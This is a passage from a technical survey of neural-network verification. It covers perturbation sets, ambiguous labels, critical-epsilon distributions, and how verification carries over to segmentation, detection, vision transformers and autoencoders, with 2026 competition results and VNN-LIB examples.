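For a given image, $x_p$ and $q_k(p)$ are fixed numbers, so the changed image is a linear function of the coefficients $c_k$. One extra layer in front of the classifier can compute this image from the coefficients, which the verifier then treats as the inputs. A cubic polynomial has only ten coefficients, so splitting the inputs becomes practical again. Any unrealistic images in the set are ones that the polynomial itself allows. A CIFAR-10 benchmark with bias fields was one source of the ReluSplitter instances in the 2026 competition.

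Rotation and camera movement are harder because the pixels do not depend linearly on the angle or position. The MetaRoom benchmark, which tests classifiers of indoor objects, projects a dense three-dimensional point cloud onto the image from every camera position in a small range, then records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives these limits as an ordinary box with a different width for each pixel. The box contains all the real views, but also many images that no camera position could produce, because the limits let the pixels vary independently.

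The boxes stay small only if the movements are tiny. The proposers give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. If each proof covers a range of 0.0005 degrees, a rotation of up to one degree in either direction needs 4,000 proofs. At the benchmark's average time limit of about three and a half minutes, this could take up to 230 hours for one image. The number of proofs grows only in proportion to the range, so the method is feasible for a few important images. However, MetaRoom's high solve rates are little evidence of robustness to movements that a person would notice.

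Another option is to let a generative model produce the changed images, in which case the guarantee depends on how realistic those images are.

### Images with more than one reasonable label

Local robustness assumes that the original label is correct for every image in the perturbation set. Some handwritten digits could be read as either a 1 or a 7, and a network that switches between these labels is not clearly wrong.

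*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, defines an oracle that assigns each image a set of acceptable labels. They call a counterexample a false positive if the network's label for it is in this set. A human expert would be the natural oracle, but thousands of images are too many to inspect, so they used groups of other networks instead. They normally accepted a label if at least three of nine networks agreed on it for MNIST, or at least four of 13 for CIFAR-10.

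The paper tests α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.03. It gives false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match only the first network in each table. Across all the networks, the tables list 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) for MNIST and 75 among 2,231 (3.4%) for CIFAR-10.

The substitute oracle is also sometimes wrong. Afzal and colleagues inspected the counterexamples for the first MNIST network at ε = 0.03 themselves. They judged 13 of the 48 supposed false positives to be real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors to be acceptable. The corrected count is 79 false positives out of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. For the first CIFAR-10 network, the corrected rate is 5.7%.

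Afzal and colleagues' remedy is to collect the acceptable labels for the original image and require the network's prediction to stay within that set everywhere in the ε-ball. This changes only the output condition of the specification, so existing verifiers need little modification. On the MNIST networks, the share of instances proved robust rose from 28.5% to 29.7%, though the second run covered slightly more instances.

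Afzal and colleagues conclude that standard local robustness can be too strict. Their results support this for individual images, but the overall effect is small, and by their own inspection about nine in ten counterexamples are real errors. At ε = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than eight brightness levels out of 255, which is too little to turn a clear 0 into a 6. If a counterexample is ambiguous, the original image must already have been ambiguous, so a dataset's owners could find most of these cases before verification by looking for images with doubtful labels.

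### One radius for every image

Networks with the same certified accuracy at one ε can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose that two networks each have a certified accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.02. In the first, the robust images have a critical ε of 0.021 and the others 0.019. In the second, these values are 0.05 and 0.001. At ε = 0.03, the first network's certified accuracy is zero, while the second's is still 60%.

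Bosman and colleagues therefore propose reporting the distribution of the critical ε over many images. They find each value with a form of binary search that tests several radii in parallel. A proof of robustness at one radius also holds for all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius also applies to all larger ones, so the program can stop those runs early. When a run times out, the critical ε is known only to lie within a range.

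For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the critical ε is normally distributed. The median critical ε and the standard deviation of its logarithm then describe the whole curve. If these are 0.02 and 0.5, about 92% of the correctly labeled images are robust at ε = 0.01 and about 8% at ε = 0.04.

This shortcut does not work for all networks. The distributions were not log-normal for most of the networks trained on adversarial examples, nor generally for convolutional networks. People most want guarantees for these networks. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification took so long that Bosman and colleagues could not obtain precise distributions. The proposal addresses the objection in principle, but it needs several verification runs per image, while certified accuracy needs only one.

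Unlike certified accuracy, the distributions also show that robustness depends partly on the image. An image with a large critical ε on one network usually has a large one on others too. The correlation is weaker for test images than for training images, and some images that are easy to attack on one network are much harder to attack on another.

### What other networks inherit

Bugs in the verifier and rounding in the computer's arithmetic can affect verdicts on every kind of network, and they may be more serious for networks other than classifiers. Each new operation needs its own bounding rule, which may contain a bug. A reconstructed image also has far more bounds to check than a classifier has margins, so at least one value is more likely to lie close enough to its limit for rounding to change the verdict.

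The restriction to tested inputs and the choice of a box as the perturbation set also carry over, since neither depends on the output. A single ε hides as much variation as before. Networks with continuous outputs add a second threshold, the amount by which the output may change, and the critical ε of an image depends on that threshold too.

When a network labels every pixel, the correct label can be ambiguous along the border of each object. An autoencoder has no labels, but somebody still has to decide which reconstructions are acceptable.

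Global robustness is the exception, because it is easier to define for an autoencoder than for a classifier. If an image of a cat is gradually turned into an image of a truck, the classifier's label has to switch abruptly at some point, but the autoencoder's reconstruction can change gradually. An autoencoder can therefore satisfy a limit on how much its output changes for a given change in the input, for every possible image.

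## Does the method carry over to segmentation, detection and transformers?

Two parts of a verifier depend on the network: the rules for bounding each kind of layer and the condition that defines acceptable outputs. Transformers that classify images have different layers but still return one score per class, so the same condition on the margins between scores applies. Segmentation and detection networks differ mainly in their output. Many use the same convolutions and ReLUs as a classifier but return a label for every pixel or a list of boxes.

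### A label for every pixel

A segmentation network divides an image into regions by assigning each pixel a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian". It computes a full set of logits for each pixel $p$, and local robustness repeats the classifier's condition at every pixel:

$$f_{p,y_p}(x)-f_{p,i}(x)>0\quad\text{for every pixel } p,\ \text{every } i\neq y_p \text{ and every } x\in B_\epsilon(x_0).$$

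A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so a 784-pixel MNIST image with eleven classes (ten digits and the background) has 7,840 margins to check instead of nine. These networks usually end in a softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. The verifier can leave out the softmax because it never changes which class has the highest score.

The condition fails as soon as one pixel at the edge of a digit can change its label, which few users would mind. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, therefore measure robustness by degree:

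- The robustness value is the share of pixels that the verifier proves will keep their correct label.
- Robustness sensitivity is the number of pixels without such a proof, divided by the number of input pixels that the attacker may change.
- Robust intersection over union (IoU) compares regions. For each label, it divides the number of pixels that have the label in both the correct and the verified segmentation by the number that have it in at least one of them. The result is the average over all labels.

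Their worked example is a 4 × 4 image in which three pixels belong to the digit 1 and thirteen to the background. An attacker may darken two pixels by one brightness level, and the example assumes that two background pixels then get the label 7. The robustness value is 14/16, or 87.5%, and the sensitivity is 2/2, or 1. The IoU is 3/3 for the label 1, 11/13 for the background and zero for the label 7, so the robust IoU, which is their average, is 0.615. Averaging over only the two labels in the correct segmentation would give 0.923, so the robust IoU depends heavily on whether the average includes labels that should not appear.

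The robustness value can be high even when the verifier proves nothing about the object. If a digit covers 100 of 784 pixels and the verifier fails on all of them but succeeds on the background, the value is still 87%. Pixel accuracy has the same weakness. One of Pal and colleagues' networks labels 96.6% of pixels correctly but has a mean IoU of only 0.62.

On the other hand, the robustness value can be too pessimistic about any single image. Suppose one pixel changes its label only when the image gets brighter, and another only when it gets darker. Neither is robust, so both count as failures, although no image in the perturbation set has more than one wrong pixel.

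### An affine layer that enlarges the image

Many segmentation networks first shrink the image to gather information from large areas, then enlarge the result to the image's original size. They often enlarge it with transposed convolution, which the decoders of autoencoders also use.

An ordinary convolution adds up neighbouring values with fixed weights. With the weights (1, 2, 1) and a step of two positions, it turns five numbers into two:

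$$(x_1,\dots,x_5)\ \mapsto\ (x_1+2x_2+x_3,\ \ x_3+2x_4+x_5).$$

A transposed convolution multiplies each input by the whole row of weights, places the copies two positions apart, and adds them where they overlap. Two numbers become five:

$$(a,b)\ \mapsto\ (a,\ 2a,\ a+b,\ 2b,\ b).$$

The convolution multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the transposed convolution multiplies its input by $W^\top$, which is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The transposed convolution does not undo the convolution, since applying the convolution to the five outputs gives $6a+b$ and $a+6b$, not $a$ and $b$.

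A transposed convolution computes only weighted sums plus a constant, so it is affine and causes no relaxation error in methods that track shared inputs. An ImageStar passes through it exactly, as it does through an ordinary convolution. In CROWN's backward pass, the step through this layer is an ordinary convolution. Interval arithmetic does lose precision, because it treats the five outputs as independent although only two numbers determine them.

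The layer does increase the work that follows. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples its pixels, so a ReLU layer after it has four times as many neurons that could be unstable.

### Small proofs for small segmentation networks

Tran, Pal and others extended star sets to segmentation in a 2021 paper, *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. Pal and colleagues took the robustness value, the sensitivity and five of their eight networks from that paper. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the NNV developers also credit it with the relaxed star sets that NNV still tries first on many problems.

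Pal and colleagues' networks segment single MNIST digits or M2NIST images, which are 64 × 84 pixels and contain up to three digits. Some have an encoder and a decoder with transposed convolutions. For the three MNIST networks, they ran NNV's approximate star sets on 100 images, darkening between one and five bright pixels by one level out of 255. The average robustness value stayed above 99.98%, so on average less than 0.16 of the 784 pixels per image lacked a proof. The average robust IoU stayed above 0.97. Both values fell as the number of darkened pixels grew.

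These results show that the star-set calculation works for such networks, but they provide little evidence about robustness. A change of one brightness level in five pixels is far smaller than the changes allowed by the ε-balls in the classifier benchmarks, where every pixel may change. Pal and colleagues report no verification results for the larger M2NIST images.

Pal and colleagues intended the networks for the verification competition, but their specification format would need changes. Competition tools treat a specification as a description of a counterexample, whereas their file lists the correct labels. A tool could answer "violated" and return the original image, because the network's output for that image matches every label in the list. The file also sets limits on the robustness value, which is a count over the whole perturbation set and not a property of any one output. A standard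 verifier would need a separate query for each pixel, and another program could then count the proofs. None of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a segmentation task.

For large segmentation networks, Hashemi and colleagues developed the conformal method described in the section on sampling. Its guarantee covers all logits of an image together, which is stronger than a separate guarantee for each pixel. If each of the 5,376 pixels in an M2NIST image kept its label for 99.9% of random perturbations, a perturbed image could still have about five changed labels on average. With a joint guarantee of 99.9%, at most one random perturbation in a thousand changes any of the covered labels.

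### Detection: one box is enough

An object detector returns boxes, each with a position, class scores and a confidence score. The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's YOLO benchmark by replacing most of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network. The resulting detector takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels and divides it into 13 × 13 cells with five candidate boxes each, 845 boxes in total. Each box has 25 outputs, so the detector returns 21,125 numbers.

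The specification does not require all these numbers to stay the same. It holds if, for every perturbed image, at least one box still finds the original object with a confidence above a set threshold τ. If $s_b$ is the confidence of box $b$ and $c$ is the object's class, one way to write this is

$$\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\ \max_b\ \min\Bigl(s_b(x)-\tau,\ \min_{i\neq c}\bigl(f_{b,c}(x)-f_{b,i}(x)\bigr)\Bigr)>0.$$

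The maximum over boxes makes detection different from classification. A classifier has to satisfy all its conditions, while a detector needs only one good box, which can be a different box for different perturbed images. Bounding each box separately can therefore miss a valid proof. Suppose two boxes have confidences $0.5+0.3t$ and $0.5-0.3t$, where $t$ depends on the perturbation and lies between −1 and 1, and the threshold is 0.4. Each confidence can fall to 0.2, so neither box stays above the threshold for every perturbation. Splitting the range of $t$ at 0 gives the proof, because the first box has confidence at least 0.5 when $t \geq 0$ and the second does when $t \leq 0$.

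In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 8. No tool found a counterexample. The developers had trained the network on adversarial examples and added a penalty on large weights, both of which can make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues do not state ε for this benchmark either.

As the developers describe it, the condition also does not limit the box's position. A 20 × 20 box could shift sideways by ten pixels, so that the old and new boxes shared only a third of their combined area, and the proof would still hold. The condition also allows additional boxes around objects that are not there. It applies to the network's raw outputs, so it does not cover the later step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes.

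A stricter specification could limit how far each edge of the box may move, which is a tolerance on a real-valued output, like those needed for autoencoders. Limiting the overlap directly is harder, because areas are products of lengths and the overlap divides one area by another. A developer could add this calculation to the end of the network as extra layers. The networks in the competition's power-grid benchmark do something similar. They predict settings for a grid, then use squares, sines and cosines to compute how badly those settings violate the physical constraints. The output condition is then a simple limit, but the verifier has to bound the added operations.

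### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. Its attention layers let the patches exchange information. From each patch $i$, a layer computes three vectors, the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$, and combines them as follows:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j.$$

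The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the average of the values using these weights.

In a convolution, the weights are fixed numbers. Here both factors of $q_i\cdot k_j$ depend on the image, and so do both factors of $a_{ij}v_j$. A verifier therefore has to enclose the product of two variables between linear functions. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, then neither $x-l_x$ nor $y-l_y$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying out gives a lower bound, and combining $u_x-x$ with $y-l_y$ gives an upper bound:

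$$l_x\,y+l_y\,x-l_xl_y\ \le\ xy\ \le\ u_x\,y+l_y\,x-u_xl_y.$$

The remaining pairs give two more bounds in the same way. All four are linear in $x$ and $y$, so backward substitution can continue through them to the queries, keys and pixels.

The error can be large. If both variables lie between −1 and 1, the bounds at $x=y=0$ are −1 and 1, although the true product is 0. In general, the largest error on each side is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. The bounds also do not account for any connection between the factors. If $x$ and $y$ are the same variable, the product is a square and cannot be negative, but the lower bound at zero is still −1.

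Softmax shows how much the form of a calculation matters. Take two scores that each lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the exponentials, their sum and the division separately gives the first weight an upper limit of about 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_1}$ first gives

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_2-s_1}}.$$

The difference $s_2-s_1$ lies between −2 and 2, so even plain intervals now give the exact range, 0.12 to 0.88. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number both bend upwards, so the verifier can bound them with lines, as it does the upward-bending part of an S-shaped function.

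The competition's transformer benchmark also avoids the nonlinear operation of layer normalisation, which transformers normally use to rescale values by their spread within the current image. It uses batch normalisation instead, which is affine after training because it then uses fixed numbers.

### Splitting curves without a kink

A single split can remove all relaxation error from a ReLU, but not from a product or an exponential. In the example above, halving the range of one factor reduces the largest error only from 1 to ½. Verifying a property with a very small margin can therefore take a great many splits, as it can with input splitting.

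The verifier must also decide where to split a neuron's input range, and the midpoint is often a poor choice. The S-shaped function tanh is almost flat above 3, so if its input ranges from −1 to 9, a split at the midpoint, 4, leaves nearly the whole bend in the lower half. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which optimises the split points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. This saves time during verification, when the search may need thousands of them. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB uses the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much each split would help, instead of computing new bounds for every candidate.

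GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, and Shi and colleagues apply it to both ordinary networks and power-grid problems. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances in the power-grid benchmark, while PyRAT solved 40. This is consistent with the claim that splitting works for general nonlinear functions, but the benchmark compares whole tools, so we can't tell how much GenBaB contributed.

### How far verification of vision transformers has come

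The α,β-CROWN team based the competition's vision transformer benchmark on its work on GenBaB. The two networks classify CIFAR-10 images and have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters:

| | Smaller number of layers | Larger number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | adversarial examples, ε = 2/255 | adversarial examples, ε = 1/255, plus a small interval loss |
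| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same at ε = 1/255. The benchmark contains 100 images per network. Its developers removed most images for which a strong attack succeeded, along with those that a basic version of CROWN could already prove. No tool found a counterexample in 2026:

| Tool | Robustness proofs (of 200) |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
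| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, came tenth overall. Its perfect score on this benchmark is surprising, since it solved only 49 of 200 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 160. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to detect errors, but this check can miss an error that affects only rare inputs. Marabou also scored 100% on this benchmark in 2023, but that result was unsound, which is a reason to wait for confirmation of ACT's score. Without ACT's proofs, 77 instances remain undecided.

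α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are better evidence of progress, because basic bound propagation had failed on all of these images. However, the networks are weak classifiers. The best convolutional network in the section on certified accuracy was proved robust on 66.04% of CIFAR-10 images at twice this ε. Neither transformer labels that many correctly even without perturbations, so no improvement in verifiers could raise their certified accuracy to that level.

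The networks are also much smaller than practical vision models. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers, has about 86 million parameters, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. On a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, it compares 196 patches with one another and computes about 5.5 million attention scores, compared with about 2,300 for the three-layer benchmark network. Each score is a sum of products that the verifier must relax, and the resulting errors pass through every later layer.

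## What should count as robustness for an autoencoder?

A perturbation harms a classifier exactly when it pushes an image across a decision boundary. An autoencoder's reconstruction has no such boundary and can only be closer to a target or further from it, and almost any change to the input will change it a little. Someone must therefore choose the target and decide how close the reconstruction must stay to it before verification can start. Pal and Johnson called the evaluation measure for such networks an open question.

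### Five candidate properties

An autoencoder is a function $g(x)=D(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ is the decoder. Let $x_0$ be the clean input, $x'$ any input in the perturbation set around $x_0$, and τ the tolerance. The names in the table are descriptive, not standard terms.

| Property | Condition for every $x'\in B_\epsilon(x_0)$ |
|---|---|
| Recovery | $\lVert g(x')-x_0\rVert_\infty<\tau$ |
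| Stability | $\lVert g(x')-g(x_0)\rVert_\infty<\tau$ |
| Fidelity | $\lVert g(x')-x'\rVert_\infty<\tau$ |
| Stable code | $\lVert E(x')-E(x_0)\rVert_\infty<\tau$ |
| Same decision | a label or anomaly flag computed from the reconstruction does not change |

Recovery is the right property for denoising, because the user wants the clean image back. Pal and Johnson chose it for their sensor signals, requiring the output to stay within a tolerance band around the undisturbed signal even when the input contained a spike.

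Compression calls for fidelity, because a program that stores photographs should return the photograph it received, including details that look like noise. Fidelity also limits how much two reconstructions can differ: if it holds with tolerance τ, then $g(x')$ and $g(x_0)$ differ by less than 2τ + ε at every pixel.

Recovery can also be defined for disturbances that affect the code instead of the image. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, study a system that sends an image's code by radio. Their perturbation set is a region of codes the receiver might pick up, and they bound the decoder's worst reconstruction error over that region.

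For anomaly detection, robustness should mean that perturbing an image does not change whether the detector flags it. The detector's autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal inputs, and the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. The detector has no access to the clean image, so it has to compare the reconstruction $g(x')$ with the perturbed image $x'$.

A stable code matters when another program uses the code, such as to search for similar images. Contractive autoencoders aim for stability by penalising large derivatives of the encoder during training. *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction* (2017) relates their training objective to the error in reconstructing the hidden representation. But a tolerance for changes in the code has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the code's scale. Dividing every entry of the code by ten and multiplying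 by ten in the decoder makes the code look ten times as stable but leaves every reconstruction the same.

Stability suits cases where no correct output is available, or where the user only wants similar inputs to give similar outputs. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) uses a probabilistic version, because a variational autoencoder draws its code at random around a mean that the encoder computes. If the encoder's standard deviations σ are fixed, one of the paper's bounds states that the clean and perturbed reconstructions lie within Euclidean distance $r$ with probability at least

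$$1-\frac{a^2\bigl(b^2\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+4\lVert\sigma\rVert_2^2\bigr)}{r^2}.$$

Here δ is the perturbation, $b$ limits how fast the mean code can change with the input, and $a$ limits how fast the decoder's output can change with the code. For $a=2$, $b=1$, a perturbation of length 0.5, $\lVert\sigma\rVert_2=0.1$ and $r=2$, the guaranteed probability is 71%.

### An autoencoder that averages two inputs

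A network with two inputs is enough to make the properties disagree. Its code is the average of the two inputs, and its decoder copies the code to both outputs:

$$g(x)=\Bigl(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2},\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Bigr).$$

Let $x_0=(1,\,0.8)$ and ε = 0.1, with values allowed to exceed 1 for simplicity. The clean reconstruction is (0.9, 0.9), and the average ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 within the perturbation set.

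- The reconstruction moves by at most 0.1 from $g(x_0)$.
- It can be 0.2 away from $x_0$. The input (0.9, 0.7) gives 0.8 in both outputs, while the first clean value is 1.
- It can also be 0.2 away from $x'$. The input (1.1, 0.7) still gives 0.9 in both outputs, which misses each input value by 0.2.

With a tolerance of 0.15, the network therefore satisfies stability but not recovery or fidelity. If a paper reported only "robust at ε = 0.1 with tolerance 0.15", readers could not tell which of these properties it had proved.

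Recovery and stability differ by the error on the clean input. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert g(x')-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\lVert g(x')-g(x_0)\rVert_\infty+\lVert g(x_0)-x_0\rVert_\infty.$$

In the example, both terms on the right are 0.1, and their sum equals the worst deviation. A stability proof therefore also gives a recovery guarantee, after one run of the network to measure the clean error.

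Some recovery requirements are also impossible for any network to meet. Suppose two clean images differ by 0.15 at one pixel and agree everywhere else. At ε = 0.1, the image halfway between them belongs to both perturbation sets. With a recovery tolerance of 0.05, its reconstruction at that pixel would have to be within 0.05 of both clean values, but those values are 0.15 apart. A failed proof may therefore mean that the specification is too strict.

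### Perfectly stable and useless

A decoder that ignores its code and always returns the same image satisfies stability for every input, every ε and every positive tolerance. In the probabilistic bound above, such a decoder has $a=0$, and the guaranteed probability is 100%. But the network is useless because its output contains no information about the input.

The next table lists the worst deviations around $x_0=(1,\,0.8)$ for the averaging network, a network that copies its input, and one that always returns (0.9, 0.9).

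| Network | From $g(x_0)$ | From $x_0$ | From $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copying | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The constant network beats the averaging network on recovery here because its fixed output happens to lie near this input. But around (0.2, 0), its deviation from the clean input is 0.9, while the averaging network's is still 0.2. A recovery proof for one image can therefore be misleading too. Recovery proofs for a varied set of images rule out a constant decoder, but stability proofs do not, however many images they cover. Anyone who reports stability should also report the clean reconstruction error, just as a classifier's certified accuracy counts only images it labels correctly.

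A network that copies its input has perfect fidelity but removes no noise. Fidelity is the wrong test for a denoiser, because a working denoiser's output must differ from its input.

### Where the tolerance comes from

How the output will be used can often determine the tolerance. In Pal and Johnson's system, the tolerance depends on the currents or voltages that the controller can take.

For images, engineers often state quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which Le and colleagues define through the mean squared error (MSE):

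$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\hat x_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{x_{\max}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $x_{\max}$ the largest possible pixel value. For pixels between 0 and 1, a minimum of 30 decibels means an MSE of at most 0.001.

A limit on mean squared error (MSE) and a limit on each pixel's error protect against different failures. In a 784-pixel image, an MSE of 0.001 allows one pixel to be wrong by 0.89 if all the others are perfect, which could erase a small mark on a scan. A band of ±τ on every pixel rules out any error larger than τ and keeps the MSE at or below τ². But guaranteeing an MSE of 0.001 this way requires a τ of about 0.032, or eight brightness levels. A reconstruction can easily exceed that limit at a few sharp edges and still look fine.

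An anomaly detector's threshold can be based on the number of false alarms its operators will accept. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses an autoencoder with a two-number code as its anomaly detector and sets the MSE threshold at 0.98, which produces four to five false alarms a month.

### An anomaly flag brings back the boundary

A detector with a threshold $t$ is a two-class classifier. If $s(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the margin of "normal" over "anomaly" is $t-s(x)$, and a verifier has to show that this margin keeps the same sign over the perturbation set.

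For the averaging network, the MSE is $\bigl(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{2}\bigr)^2$. It is 0.01 at $x_0$ and ranges from 0 to 0.04 over the perturbation set. With a threshold of 0.05, no perturbation can trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 0.02, the input (1.1, 0.7) triggers a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.005, the detector flags $x_0$ itself, and an attacker can avoid detection by changing the input to (0.9, 0.9).

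Hiding an anomaly is usually the more dangerous of these failures. *EcoDefender* (2025) describes a detector for traffic from internet-connected devices and uses the same argument as classifiers with built-in limits. If the score exceeds the threshold by more than $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of perturbation, then a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ cannot turn the alarm off. The paper's tests are empirical and use deliberately perturbed traffic.

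The choice of threshold affects the certificate as much as the network does. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to a diffusion-based anomaly detector. Because the certified radius depends heavily on the threshold, the paper also reports a certified AUC, which combines detection and false-alarm rates over many thresholds. For images of metal grids, it is 98.2% at a Euclidean radius of 0.2. Like all smoothing certificates, this result applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one.

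A verifier can prove that an autoencoder's flag stays constant around an input even when the flag is wrong. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct inputs perfectly at any distance from its training data. In one of their examples, the normal data lie on the diagonal, where both values are equal, and the autoencoder projects inputs onto that diagonal, as the averaging network does. The input (1000, 1000) comes back unchanged and gets a score of zero. Within ε = 0.1 of it, the MSE never exceeds 0.01, so at a threshold of 0.05 a verifier would correctly prove that the flag stays "normal", even though the input is far from the training data. Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in nonlinear autoencoders, including some whose code was a single number.

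### A band as a list of linear conditions

Recovery and stability are easy to write down for a verifier, because the target is a fixed list of numbers. For stability, the user runs the network once to obtain $g(x_0)$. A band around $n$ outputs then consists of a lower and an upper limit for each, which makes $2n$ linear conditions. The recovery query for the averaging network, with a tolerance of 0.15, reads as follows in VNN-LIB 1.0:

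```
(assert (and (<= 0.9 X0) (<= X0 1.1)))
(assert (and (<= 0.7 X1) (<= X1 0.9)))
(assert (or (<= Y0 0.85) (>= Y0 1.15) (<= Y1 0.65) (>= Y1 0.95)))
```

The last line lists the four ways to leave the band. A solver should return "sat", possibly with the input (0.9, 0.7). For stability, the limits become 0.75 and 1.05 for both outputs, and the result is "unsat".

A 28 × 28 image requires the 1,568 bounds mentioned earlier, compared with nine margins for a classifier, and a colour image from CIFAR-10 requires 6,144. Breaking any one condition gives a counterexample, so a proof has to cover them all. Suppose a verifier's bound has a 0.1% chance of being too loose for any given condition, independently of the others. The verifier would then prove all nine margins about 99% of the time, but all 1,568 conditions only about 21% of the time. Real bounds are not independent, since neighbouring pixels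 share many neurons, so these figures only illustrate why a long list of conditions is harder to prove.

### Building the property into the network

Fidelity doesn't fit this format, because its target $x'$ varies with the input. Competition benchmarks solve the same problem by changing the network. LinearizeNN, described by Ladner and colleagues, concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway. The task is to check that the controller's output $Y$ stays near a simple linear model of it:

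$$Ax+b+U_{lb}\ \le\ Y\ \le\ Ax+b+U_{ub}.$$

The limits depend on $x$, so the benchmark's designers added a skip connection that carries the input past all the layers to the output. Another linear layer then combines the input with the autoencoder's output, so the remaining condition compares outputs with constants.

For an autoencoder, the added layer computes $h(x)=g(x)-x$, and fidelity requires $h(x)$ to stay within ±τ of zero. The subtraction should take place inside the network so that the verifier can track the inputs that $g(x)$ and $x$ share. In the averaging example, the first output lies in [0.8, 1.0] and the first input in [0.9, 1.1]. Subtracting these ranges gives [−0.3, 0.1]. Linear bound propagation through the added layer simplifies the difference to $(x_2-x_1)/2$, which gives the exact range, [−0.2, 0]. Only this second range is within a tolerance of 0.25.

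Added layers can also compute a whole error measure. In ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark mentioned earlier, they measure violations of the constraints on power balance, line capacity, generator limits and voltage. The designers put these calculations into the network because VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine functions.

In the same way, a few extra layers can subtract the target from the reconstruction, square the differences and average them. The MSE is then a single output, and one condition replaces 1,568. The problem does not become 1,568 times easier, though. If an error $d$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the best linear upper bound on its square is

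$$d^2\le(l+u)\,d-lu.$$

If every pixel's error lies between −0.2 and 0.2, each squared error is at most 0.04, and so is the MSE. This bound on the MSE may be loose, because there may be no image in which all pixels reach their worst error together. Even for a linear autoencoder, finding the true maximum of the MSE over a box of inputs is NP-hard in general, although a closed formula gives the exact range of each output pixel.

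The mean absolute error is a compromise. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, since $|d|=\mathrm{ReLU}(d)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$, but this adds 1,568 neurons for an MNIST image. Standard splitting methods for ReLUs still apply.

If a classifier makes the decision from the reconstruction, the user can attach that classifier to the decoder. The output conditions are then the usual nine margins, and no tolerance is needed. The combined network is deeper than either part, so its bounds are likely to be looser.

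### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express directly

Roy and colleagues point out that changing the network means the verifier no longer checks the file that runs in practice. When designers merge two copies of a network into one file, solvers also can't share bounds between the copies. VNN-LIB 2.0 addresses both problems. Matthew Daggitt announced its release in December 2025 on vnn-list, a mailing list for the field.

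A query can now declare several networks and relate their inputs and outputs. Without its version line, the following query asks whether any two nearby inputs between 0 and 1 make the averaging network's first output differ by 0.15 or more:

```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g2
  (equal-to g)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))
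(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0) (<= 0.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 V[0]) (<= V[0] 1.0) (<= 0.0 V[1]) (<= V[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -0.1 (- V[0] X[0])) (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1)))
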